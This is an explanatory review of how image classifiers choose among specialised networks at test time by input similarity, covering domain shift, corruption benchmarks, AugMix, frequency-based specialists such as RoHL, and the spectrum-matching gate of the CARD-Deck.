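# Choosing among specialised models at test time by input similarity: methods, behaviour under domain shift and evaluation

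## Specialised models, gates and domain shift

An image classifier usually uses a single neural network for every image. Some systems instead keep several networks, called *specialists* or experts, each trained to do well on one kind of input, such as noisy or blurred photographs. A rule or small network called the *gate* selects which specialist to use at test time, when the data arrive. In work on language models, the gate is mostly called a router. Many gates select by similarity. They compute a quantity from the incoming image, the *input statistic*, and compare it with the same quantity for stored samples of each specialist's training data, the *reference set*. The specialist with the closest match then classifies the image.

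Choosing among specialised models at test time is meant to help because networks do badly on data unlike their training data. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained network at 94.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and at 73.46% on corrupted copies of the same test images.

### Two kinds of domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the shift can change the distribution of images, $P(x)$, or the relation between image and label, $P(y\mid x)$.

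Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) give a medical example of each in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. In the first, they imagine a prostate-cancer model developed on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla magnet and then used with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The scans look different, but the machine doesn't affect whether the patient has a tumour. In the other, several hospitals join one project and apply slightly different grading scales, so the same scan would get different labels at different hospitals.

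A gate that uses only inputs may be able to respond to the new scanner, but it cannot respond to the new grading scale, because a change of scale leaves every input statistic the same at both hospitals. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for the change of scale without further assumptions, other than recalibrating the labels or relabelling some of the data.

A change in the inputs is usually called *covariate shift*, and a change in their relation to the outcome is called *concept shift*. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adds *label shift*, a change in the proportions of the labels. Real cases tend to mix them. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* attributes a model's loss of performance at new institutions to several differences between the datasets. In the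 Duke test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection, and the patients' ages also differed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the common assumption that covariate shift leaves $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged, since an unmeasured factor can change both the inputs and their relation to the outcome.

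### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence on gates for images comes from a cleaner setting. A *corruption* is a low-level change to an image that leaves its content recognisable; a frog in fog is still a frog. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs for 15 of them:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
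- defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image. CIFAR-10-C applies them to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, giving 750,000 images. ImageNet-C applies them to the validation images of ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The labels carry over from the originals, so these benchmarks test only a change in the inputs.

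The corruptions are for testing only. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that researchers who fit a model to them directly will overestimate its robustness, and they provide four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation) for development. The later C-bar test sets use corruptions chosen to be unlike the original ones.

Scoring works as follows. Let $E_{c,s}$ be the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. On CIFAR-10-C the usual summary is the plain mean over all 75 combinations,

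$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s},$$

and accuracy is 100% minus that. On ImageNet-C the convention is to divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network, before averaging:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich report a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7% for ResNet-50, a standard network. This means that, averaged over corruption types, ResNet-50 makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of the corrupted images. Because mCE is easy to confuse with the plain error rate, it is safer to report both, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does.

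An equally weighted average also hides how gains are distributed across corruptions. If a gate raises accuracy by 15 points on one corruption and has no effect on the other fourteen, the average rises by one point, the same as if accuracy had improved by one point on every corruption. Readers can distinguish these cases only from the separate results for each corruption.

A single network can also improve greatly without a gate. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) cut one network's error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.5% to 10.9% by training it on randomly altered and mixed copies of the images, excluding alterations that overlapped with the test corruptions. The fair baseline for a set of specialists is a single network trained in a similar way.

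### Frequency in an image

Several gates compare images by their frequency content. Any image can be built by adding up striped wave patterns of different widths, directions and strengths, and a frequency spectrum lists how strong each pattern is. Wide stripes are the low frequencies, which carry coarse shapes such as a bright sky above dark ground. Narrow stripes are the high frequencies, which are needed for sharp edges, fine texture and pixel-to-pixel noise.

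Corruptions change an image's frequency spectrum. Blur acts as a low-pass filter. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which removes narrow stripes and leaves wide ones nearly untouched. Random pixel noise adds some strength at every frequency, but it shows most at high frequencies, where ordinary photographs have little. A spectrum can therefore reveal a good deal about how a picture was corrupted but rather little about whether it shows a frog or a truck, which is roughly what one wants from an input statistic. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) describes the CARD-Deck, a set of compressed networks with a gate that uses the spectrum.

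### Two specialists and a gate

Suppose there are two specialists, N for noisy images and B for blurred ones, and each gives a probability for "cat" and for "dog". Nearly every way of combining them fits one formula:

$$p(y\mid x)=w_N(x)\,p_N(y\mid x)+w_B(x)\,p_B(y\mid x),$$

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. *Hard selection* puts all the weight on one specialist. *Soft weighting* lets both count, in proportions that depend on the input. *Plain averaging* gives each a half, always. A *static blend* also ignores the input but allows unequal weights, say 0.7 and 0.3 for everything.

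In an invented example, N and B classify two noisy photographs of cats. N gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 on the first and 0.9 on the second, while B gives it 0.1 and 0.2.

| Rule | Weight on N | First photo, P(cat) | Second photo, P(cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard selection, gate picks N | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Soft weighting | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Plain averaging | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Hard selection, gate picks B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

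On the first photograph, averaging gives the wrong answer, "dog", and a gate corrects it by picking N. On the second, averaging is already correct, so a gate can change the answer only by picking B, which makes it wrong. A gate can improve on averaging only for inputs where the average is wrong and some specialist is right. To raise overall accuracy, it must correct more answers on those inputs than it gets wrong on inputs where the average was right.

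The *oracle gate* is a hypothetical gate that always selects a classifier that gets the sample right, if there is one, as defined by Oliveira, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018) in *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection*. It gives an upper limit on accuracy, which depends on how often the oracle may choose. Suppose specialist N is right on 90 of 100 noisy images, and specialist B is right on 60, including five of the ten that N misses. An oracle that chooses separately for each image gets 95 right, while one that must use a single specialist for all the noisy images gets 90.

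The oracle's accuracy is also a limit only for methods that select one model, since averaging can give the right answer when every model is wrong. For example, with a third class, "fox", and an input whose correct class is cat, N might give cat 0.45 and dog 0.55 while B gives cat 0.45 and fox 0.55. Both models are wrong, so the oracle fails, but their average ranks cat first, with 0.45 against 0.275 for each of the other classes.

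### Where the idea comes from

The modern gate goes back to Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. When one network learns several subtasks, learning one disturbs the others. To address this interference, they used several small networks and a gating network whose outputs, made positive and scaled to sum to one, served as the weights.

If a mixture of experts is trained to reduce the error of its blended output, each expert learns to correct the error left by the others, and many experts end up contributing to each case. Jacobs and colleagues therefore scored each expert on its own complete answer, as though the gate picked one expert at random with probability equal to its weight. Training then tended to assign a single expert to each case.

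Mixtures of four or eight experts were trained on four vowels spoken by 50 people and tested on 25 other speakers. The mixtures and single networks of similar size both got 90% of the test cases right, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the training data. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with a weight of almost zero.

A second line of work, *dynamic classifier selection*, starts from existing classifiers. Woźniak (2014) traces it to Dasarathy and Sheela, who in 1979 used a simple linear classifier for most inputs and a nearest-neighbour classifier in the region where the two disagreed. Woods, Bowyer and Kegelmeyer (1996), in *Combination of Multiple Classifiers Using Local Accuracy Estimates*, used only the classifier that was most accurate on labelled samples near each new input.

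A year later Giacinto and Roli, in *Adaptive Selection of Image Classifiers*, applied a similar rule to aerial images of English farmland, choosing among four classifiers using the 20 nearest labelled pixels. Selection reached 93.10% accuracy, against 90.38% for a majority vote, 89.48% for averaging and 90.71% for the best single classifier. However, the labelled and test pixels came from the same set of images, so there was no domain shift. The method also used a record of which classifiers had been right on each neighbour, which a pure similarity gate lacks. Closeness to a specialist's training data is weaker evidence, because the specialist may still perform poorly there.

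### Gates trained with their experts and gates added later

In the 1991 design, the gate and the experts learn together, each adjusting to the other. The alternative is to train the experts first and add a gate afterwards. Jacobs and colleagues mention a forerunner of this approach by Hampshire and Waibel (1989), who trained each expert separately on a subtask assigned in advance. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) covers a few dozen systems of the second type, most of them built from language models that different people had fine-tuned independently.

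In *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026), a training signal that favoured complementary experts also made the routers' predictions more diverse. Because the experts and routers were trained jointly, the gain cannot be credited to better routing alone. When the experts are frozen, any difference in results between two gates comes from the gates.

*Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) is a pure example of the second approach. The task is to steer many agents across a grid without collisions. Suzuki and Okumura fine-tuned copies of one network on four kinds of map (mazes, warehouses, rooms and random obstacles), froze them, and trained a small router to weight their outputs based on each agent's local observations. The mixture generally beat the original network. However, a single network with as many parameters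 as the whole mixture, given the same fine-tuning, did as well or better, so part of the mixture's apparent gain from specialisation may come from its size.

*DeltaForge* (2026), a system for driving models, trains its router on roughly 1% of each domain's data to favour the experts with the smallest errors. It then freezes the router and retrains parts of the experts using the router's choices, so the experts are no longer independent models.

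### What the gate has to go on

Results also depend on what information the gate receives at test time. There are four common arrangements:

- **One input.** This works anywhere, but a statistic computed from one picture reflects its subject as well as its corruption.
- **An unlabelled batch.** Averaging over many images cancels out most of the differences in subject. It helps only if the batch comes from one domain, which a benchmark run one corruption at a time guarantees and a mixed queue of uploads does not.
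- **A stream.** Fog rarely comes and goes between two frames of a video, so earlier inputs are evidence about the current one, up to the moment the domain changes.
- **A few labels.** With a *labelled probe*, a small labelled sample from the new domain, one can measure which specialist does best there. Of the four, only this one can expose a changed relation between image and label.

Published descriptions do not always make clear how much target data a method uses to choose its experts. Yadav and colleagues call a method "zero-shot" even when it needs a whole unlabelled dataset from the target task, though they admit that the term is a slight misnomer. One such method assigns every unlabelled example to its closest expert, then uses the expert with the most assignments for the entire task. Another method with the same label weights its experts afresh for each query, using far less information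 about the target task.

When test inputs arrive as a batch or a stream, *test-time adaptation* is an alternative to selection. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics of ImageNet-C who object that the benchmark assumes a model has no information about a corruption, even after the model has encountered it many times. Test-time adaptation uses those earlier encounters to change the model itself. Some methods continue training its parameters on the unlabelled test data. Others change only the normalisation statistics. Many networks rescale their internal signals by a mean and a spread stored during training, and these methods replace the stored values with ones computed from the incoming images.

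When a method selects among fixed models, each specialist computes the same function throughout testing, so a bad choice on one batch does not harm predictions on the next. But if every specialist gets an image wrong, hard selection will too, whereas an adapted network might get it right.

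## Training specialists that fail on different inputs

Even an oracle gate, which picks a correct specialist for each input whenever there is one, gains nothing from specialists that fail on the same inputs. If specialist A has an error rate of $e_A$, and A and B are both wrong on a share $e_{AB}$ of the inputs, the oracle lowers the error rate by $e_A-e_{AB}$ compared with using A alone. This reduction is zero if B fails on every input where A fails.

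*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures such joint failures as *wrong agreement*, how often two models give the same wrong answer, and *wrong disagreement*, how often they give different wrong answers. The two are equally bad for hard selection, but plain averaging can sometimes recover from wrong disagreement, as in the earlier cat, dog and fox example.

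Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights already make somewhat different errors. Specialists should differ more, and in a way that a gate can predict. The usual method is *augmentation*, which means altering the training images while keeping their labels.

### AugMix, pixel noise and contrast change

AugMix, the augmentation method of Hendrycks and colleagues, works as follows:

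1. Choose one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image, shearing it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them in sequence. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
2. Average the three altered copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to one.
3. Mix the result with the original image in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered image, then train the network on the original and both altered versions.

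The training loss has two parts. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the network's class probabilities for the original and the two altered images, and $M$ is their mean, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big).$$

The first term penalises wrong answers on the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term penalises the network for giving different answers to the three versions.

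Mixing helps because a long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable, while a blend stays close to the original. On CIFAR-10-C, applying one random chain per image cut a Wide ResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing several chains reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it further to 11.2%.

Gaussian augmentation is simpler. It adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every pixel. Diffenderfer and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.1 and applied the noise with probability one half. They trained the same network, a ResNet-18, in three ways, with these accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C:

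| Test images | Ordinary training | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 95.1 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 46.5 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 87.7 | 89.9 |
| Motion blur | 78.1 | 92.4 | 80.9 |
| Fog | 88.2 | 92.2 | 81.9 |
| Contrast | 78.2 | 91.0 | 70.6 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 73.7 | 89.2 | 85.6 |

The Gaussian network is a specialist. It does almost ten points better than the AugMix network on Gaussian noise but twenty points worse on contrast, where it also does worse than the ordinary network. The AugMix network is closer to a generalist and is ahead on ten of the 15 corruptions. Using the better of the two for each corruption would give a mean of 90.6%, a little over one point above AugMix alone. A gate can therefore gain little from choosing between very different specialists if one of them is better nearly everywhere.

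Contrast change, the third kind of augmentation, moves pixel values towards or away from the image's average. Unlike pixel noise, it mostly affects low frequencies.

### Mapping a network's errors by frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, developed a test that shows which frequencies a network is sensitive to. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they took a single striped pattern $U_{i,j}$, scaled to length one, and added it to a test image $X$:

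$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $v$ sets the strength of the pattern, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Each colour channel gets its own perturbation. Each point on a *Fourier heat map* is the error rate on many images altered in this way, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the map and the highest at the edges. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used $v=4$ and 1,000 test images.

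An ordinarily trained network made many errors under perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. When Yin and colleagues added random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the Gaussian-augmented one. In Hendrycks and colleagues' heat map, AugMix kept the ordinary network's robustness at low frequencies and improved on it at middle and high ones.

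To relate these maps to real corruptions, Yin and colleagues measured how much of each corruption is high-frequency. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted image and $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the share is

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}.$$

Gaussian noise augmentation tended to help on corruptions with a large share of their energy at high frequencies and to hurt on those with a small share, such as fog and contrast.

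Fog is an exception to this pattern. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns in the heat map, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to do without high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in photographs. Training on data that matched fog's spectrum did not produce a fog specialist, so a gate that chooses specialists by matching spectra may choose badly.

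Later work measures sensitivity without adding patterns one at a time. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) takes the gradient of a network with respect to its input, which shows how small changes to each pixel affect the network, and computes that gradient's frequency spectrum. It also adds a training penalty that shifts a network's sensitivity towards chosen frequencies, which is another possible way to make specialists. However, such training can make little difference. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a frequency-based method worked best on blur, while a contrastive method, which trains a network to represent images of the same class alike, helped on more corruptions. The two methods raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by only 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively.

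### RoHL: one high-frequency and one low-frequency specialist

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) used these trade-offs to build RoHL, a pair of specialists with one robust to high-frequency corruptions and the other to low-frequency ones.

The high-frequency specialist has an extra penalty on its first layer. Each filter in that layer produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Noise makes neighbouring numbers jump up and down. The *total variation* of a map $\mathbf{x}$ adds up these jumps:

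$$\mathcal{L}_{TV}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_{i,j}\Big(|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|+|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|\Big).$$

During training, the network minimises its usual classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ plus the total variation of all the first-layer maps $\mathbf{F}_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\lambda\sum_c\mathcal{L}_{TV}(\mathbf{F}_c),\qquad \lambda=10^{-5}.$$

The penalty favours filters that respond smoothly, so less noise reaches the later layers. It worked best on the first layer. In a smaller experiment with 100 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, adding the penalty to AugMix cut the error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised the error on clean ones from 11.8% to 14.8%. It also made the network worse on the brightness, contrast and fog corruptions.

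For the full ImageNet experiment, Saikia and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. DeepAugment distorts training photographs by passing them through image-processing networks with randomly altered weights. They trained the high-frequency specialist with the total-variation penalty, then fine-tuned it on images with Gaussian noise and blur. For the low-frequency specialist, they fine-tuned a publicly available network on images with changed contrast. RoHL takes the unweighted average of the two networks' class probabilities as its prediction.

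| Model | Clean error (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network with AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| High-frequency specialist alone | 26.4 | 52.6 |
| Low-frequency specialist alone | 23.4 | 52.8 |
| Average of two like networks | 24.0 | 51.9 |
| RoHL without the fine-tuning | 23.6 | 49.7 |
| RoHL | 22.7 | 47.9 |

Neither specialist alone is much better than the standard network, but averaging the two gives an mCE 4.7 points lower than the better specialist's. Averaging two similar networks lowered mCE by only 1.7 points compared with one. RoHL also has a lower clean error than either of its members, so the high-frequency specialist helps even on clean images, where it is the weaker of the two.

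The results for individual corruptions are less even. Compared with the two similar networks, RoHL cut the normalised error from 43 to 36 on Gaussian noise and from 46 to 35 on contrast, which both resemble its fine-tuning data. The three noise corruptions and contrast account for more than half of the net improvement. RoHL did worse on motion blur (56 against 49) and zoom blur (66 against 61), although one specialist had trained on blurred images. The version without fine-tuning beat the two similar networks on both blurs, so fine-tuning seems to have caused the higher error.

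The main comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from specialisation, because the two similar networks had no extra training on noise, blur or contrast. The 100-class experiment includes a fairer control, in which fine-tuning each of two AugMix networks on noise, blur and contrast reduced their error on corrupted images from 39.1% to 29.0%. Fine-tuning one network on noise and blur and the other on contrast gave an error of 28.4%, and adding the total-variation penalty to the first network lowered this to 25.9%. Most of the improvement in that experiment came from the additional augmentations, and dividing them between specialists added little.

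#### Weather, other shifts and adaptation

Saikia and colleagues also tested RoHL on DAWN, a collection of 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. They fine-tuned the networks on objects cropped from clear-weather driving scenes and tested them on objects cropped from DAWN. RoHL's mean error was 14.5%, against 16.2% for a pair of similar networks and 16.4% for a single network. Its advantage over the pair was largest in snow (10.6% against 13.5%) and sandstorms (19.0% against 21.4%), and almost absent in rain (10.6% against 10.8%). In object detection, where the system must also locate the objects, RoHL was far better than the pair in snow but slightly worse in fog and rain.

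The benefit was smaller for shifts that are not corruptions. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, RoHL's error was 0.7 points lower than that of the two similar networks. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and against varied backgrounds, it was 1.5 points lower but still 70.8%. Specialising in different frequencies gives networks no particular advantage in recognising objects in unusual positions.

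Saikia and colleagues then recomputed the networks' batch-normalisation statistics from the unlabelled images of each corrupted test set. This reduced mCE from 47.9% to 41.2% for RoHL and from 51.9% to 44.7% for the two similar networks, so specialisation still helped after adaptation. However, a single adapted network reached 45.4%, better than RoHL without adaptation. When a large batch from one domain is available, adapting one model may reduce error more than adding a second.

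RoHL has no gate. Saikia and colleagues tried learned ways of merging the two predictions but found that the improvement did not justify the added complexity. Their results support training models with different weaknesses, but give no reason to think that choosing between such models is much better than averaging them.

### Pruning makes several networks affordable

Storing several networks takes several times the memory of one, unless each is small. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) groups RoHL with the CARD-Deck as methods that combine augmentations through several models, but the CARD-Deck uses *pruned* networks, from which most of the weights have been removed. In the most accurate version, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network, deleted the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the learning rate to its early value and trained again, repeating the cycle until about 5% of the weights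 remained. This reduced a ResNet-18 from 358 megabits to 17.9, and with AugMix its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 89.6%, against 89.2% for the full network. Six pruned copies of a larger network, WideResNet-18, took 428.7 megabits together, less than a third of the 1,429 needed for one full copy. Diffenderfer and colleagues say that achieving these theoretical savings would require specialised hardware. The repeated cycles also make training longer.

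### How different the models need to be

Difference between models is useful only if they remain accurate. For plain averaging this follows from an identity called the *ambiguity decomposition*, which *OPERA* (2026) uses to justify combining different medical-image models. If $M$ models predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for a quantity whose true value is $y$, and $\bar f$ is their average, then

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

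The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' average squared error minus the spread (variance) of their predictions. For example, if the true value is 1 and two models predict 0.5 and 0.9, their average squared error is 0.13 and their spread is 0.04, so the average prediction has a squared error of 0.09. More spread helps only if the models' average squared error rises by less than the spread does.

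Recent attempts to increase diversity directly have run into this limit. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes "learner collusion", in which models trained together become more diverse without generalising better. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that starting image-generating diffusion models from more widely spread random weights made their outputs more varied, but combining the models still brought no improvement.

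Researchers disagree about how much diversity matters under domain shift. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews both sides. Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that several small networks together beat one large network by a substantial margin on shifted data, although the two approaches performed similarly on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that the performance of such groups under shift mostly follows from their performance on ordinary data. According to the review, how to encourage useful diversity in general is an open problem.

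Two results from 2026 favour making models differ deliberately. *ST-LoRA* (2026) compared groups of models that label the pixels of farm images. Groups whose members differed in both augmentation and training progress were more robust under shift, and had better-calibrated uncertainty, than groups whose members differed only in training progress. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) removes models whose internal representations depend on one another under corruption, then trains a combiner for the rest. Its mCE on ImageNet-C was 4.2 points lower than that of a standard group of independently trained networks, and the gain on noise was 7.4 points. The method changes both the set of models and how they are combined, so these results do not isolate the effect of removing similar models.

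Tests of diversity must also include shifted data. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, made variants of one network by randomly disturbing a hidden layer and adjusting the next layer to compensate. The variants agreed on ordinary data but could differ elsewhere. By contrast, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested models that share most of their parameters, which uses fewer resources than separate networks. On handwritten digits, these models almost never disagreed, even when the images were shifted, so a gate's choice among them would have made almost no difference.

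*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network also tend to be too alike for combining them to bring meaningful gains. RoHL partly avoids this because it trains its high-frequency specialist separately with the total-variation penalty before the final fine-tuning.

Another solution is to give each network a different version of the input. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained networks on edges, greyscale images, blurred images and other simple transformations of the same photograph. For example, a change in brightness has little effect on a network that receives only edges. Using different inputs helps because averaging similar models cancels their random differences but not the errors they share from relying on the same features.

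## Choosing by frequency spectrum: the CARD-Deck

RoHL averages its two specialists on every image. The CARD-Deck, which Diffenderfer and colleagues published in the same year, has specialists that differ in a similar way but adds a gate to choose between them. Each CARD (compact, accurate and robust deep network) is a pruned network, and a deck is a set of two, four or six of them. Half the networks in every deck were trained with AugMix and the other half with Gaussian noise.

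Diffenderfer and colleagues tested two versions of each deck, both containing the same frozen networks. The "domain-agnostic" version takes a plain average over all the networks, and the "domain-adaptive" version uses the gate.

### How the gate works

The gate takes test images in batches of $M=100$ and makes one choice for the whole batch, which assumes that all the images have the same kind of corruption. It works as follows:

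1. For each image, compute the power of every striped pattern, which is the square of its strength. Then average the power over all patterns with the same stripe width, whatever their direction. This gives a short list of numbers, the *radially averaged power spectrum*, running from wide stripes to narrow ones.
2. Replace each number in the list by its reciprocal, so that 100 becomes 0.01.
3. Scale the list so that, as a vector, it has length one.
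4. Average the 100 lists from the batch.
5. For each augmentation, find the closest match among $P=5{,}000$ stored lists, which come from training images with that augmentation.
6. Choose the augmentation with the closer match, and average the predictions of only those networks that trained with it.

In symbols, let $S_k(x)$ be the average power of image $x$ in frequency band $k$. Steps 2 and 3 turn the spectrum into the vector

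$$\phi(x)=\frac{q(x)}{\lVert q(x)\rVert},\qquad q_k(x)=\frac{1}{S_k(x)}.$$

If $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the test images and $z^a_1,\dots,z^a_P$ are the stored samples for augmentation $a$, the distance is

$$d_a=\min_{1\le j\le P}\;\Big\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi(x_i)-\phi(z^a_j)\Big\rVert .$$

The gate picks the augmentation with the smallest $d_a$. In the first section's terms, this is hard selection between two groups, followed by plain averaging within the chosen group.

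Diffenderfer and colleagues store the spectra in a KD-tree to find the closest match quickly. The tree repeatedly divides the stored points in two, so a search can skip regions too far away to contain the nearest point. Only the nearest spectrum in each group counts, not the group's average. Adding samples to a group can only make its nearest one closer, so a fair comparison needs reference sets of equal size for the two groups.

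### A worked example

Suppose the spectrum has only three bands and each group has one stored spectrum. The AugMix sample looks much like an ordinary photograph, while the Gaussian sample has more power in the narrow stripes. All the images in the test batch have the same spectrum, so averaging over the batch changes nothing.

| | Power (low, middle, high) | After reciprocals and scaling |
|---|---|---|
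| AugMix reference | 100, 10, 1 | 0.010, 0.099, 0.995 |
| Gaussian reference | 100, 12, 4 | 0.038, 0.316, 0.948 |
| Test batch | 100, 11, 3 | 0.029, 0.263, 0.964 |

The test batch is about 0.167 from the AugMix reference and 0.056 from the Gaussian one, so the Gaussian group is selected because its reference is about three times closer. Without the reciprocals, the distances would be 0.022 and 0.014, and the Gaussian group would still be selected, but by a much smaller margin.

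If one scales the raw powers to length one, the low band dominates, so almost every photograph gives a vector close to (1, 0, 0) and differences at high frequencies barely count. Taking reciprocals gives the weakest band the largest number. The result then depends mainly on the ratio of high-band to middle-band power, which is 0.10 for the AugMix reference, 0.33 for the Gaussian reference and 0.27 for the test batch.

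The reciprocal also makes the gate less sensitive to the subject of the picture. Suppose the test images contain more sky, which doubles their low-frequency power and changes their spectrum to (200, 11, 3). With reciprocals, the distances are 0.166 to the AugMix reference and 0.060 to the Gaussian one, almost the same as before. Without them, the distances become 0.045 and 0.069, and the gate picks the AugMix group even though the noise has not changed.

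Pixel noise adds roughly equal power to every frequency band. If an ordinary photograph has power (100, 10, 1) in its low, middle and high bands, adding one unit to each gives (101, 11, 2), an increase of 1% in the low band and 100% in the high one. A statistic dominated by the high band is therefore sensitive to noise, but it will also respond to anything else that alters that band, such as resizing or compressing the images.

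### What the spectrum leaves out

Averaging the spectrum over directions discards information about orientation. A camera that moves sideways blurs vertical edges and leaves horizontal ones sharp, but the averaged spectrum shows only a partial loss of high frequencies, much like that from a weaker blur in all directions.

Scaling to length one discards the overall strength of the patterns. Lowering an image's contrast weakens all its stripes by the same proportion, and the scaling cancels this change. The gate therefore receives the same input for a low-contrast image as for the original, apart from small effects such as the rounding of pixel values. This does little harm in the CARD-Deck, because the AugMix networks are the better choice for both ordinary and low-contrast images. A deck with a low-contrast specialist would need a different statistic.

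The gate also uses no information about the networks themselves. Diffenderfer and colleagues support this approach with a theorem about the distance between test and training data, but the right choice can depend on which networks are in the deck. On impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the Gaussian network was slightly more accurate than the AugMix one when both had about 80% of their weights pruned (89.1% against 88.6%). With about 95% pruned, the AugMix network was more accurate (89.6% against 88.9%). Diffenderfer and colleagues suggest that a better similarity measure might account for features of the networks, such as how heavily they are pruned.

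### Accuracy in 2021 and RobustBench's ranking since

The best deck had six WideResNet-18 networks, each with 95% of its weights removed. Diffenderfer and colleagues pruned them by *learning-rate rewinding* (LRR), the cycle of pruning, resetting the learning rate and retraining described in the previous section. In 2021 this deck reached 96.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.75% on CIFAR-10-C. It reached 80.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, and 71.3% on the corrupted version. Diffenderfer and colleagues presented these results as a new state of the art.

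Comparing simpler versions of the same system shows where the improvement on CIFAR-10-C came from:

| WideResNet-18 model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One unpruned AugMix network | 95.6 | 89.3 |
| One pruned AugMix network | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Six pruned networks, plain averaging | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| Six pruned networks with the gate | 96.8 | 92.75 |

The full system is almost 3.5 points better than the unpruned network. Pruning accounts for 1.5 points, and averaging six networks, half of them trained on Gaussian noise, accounts for another 1.9. The gate adds about 0.05.

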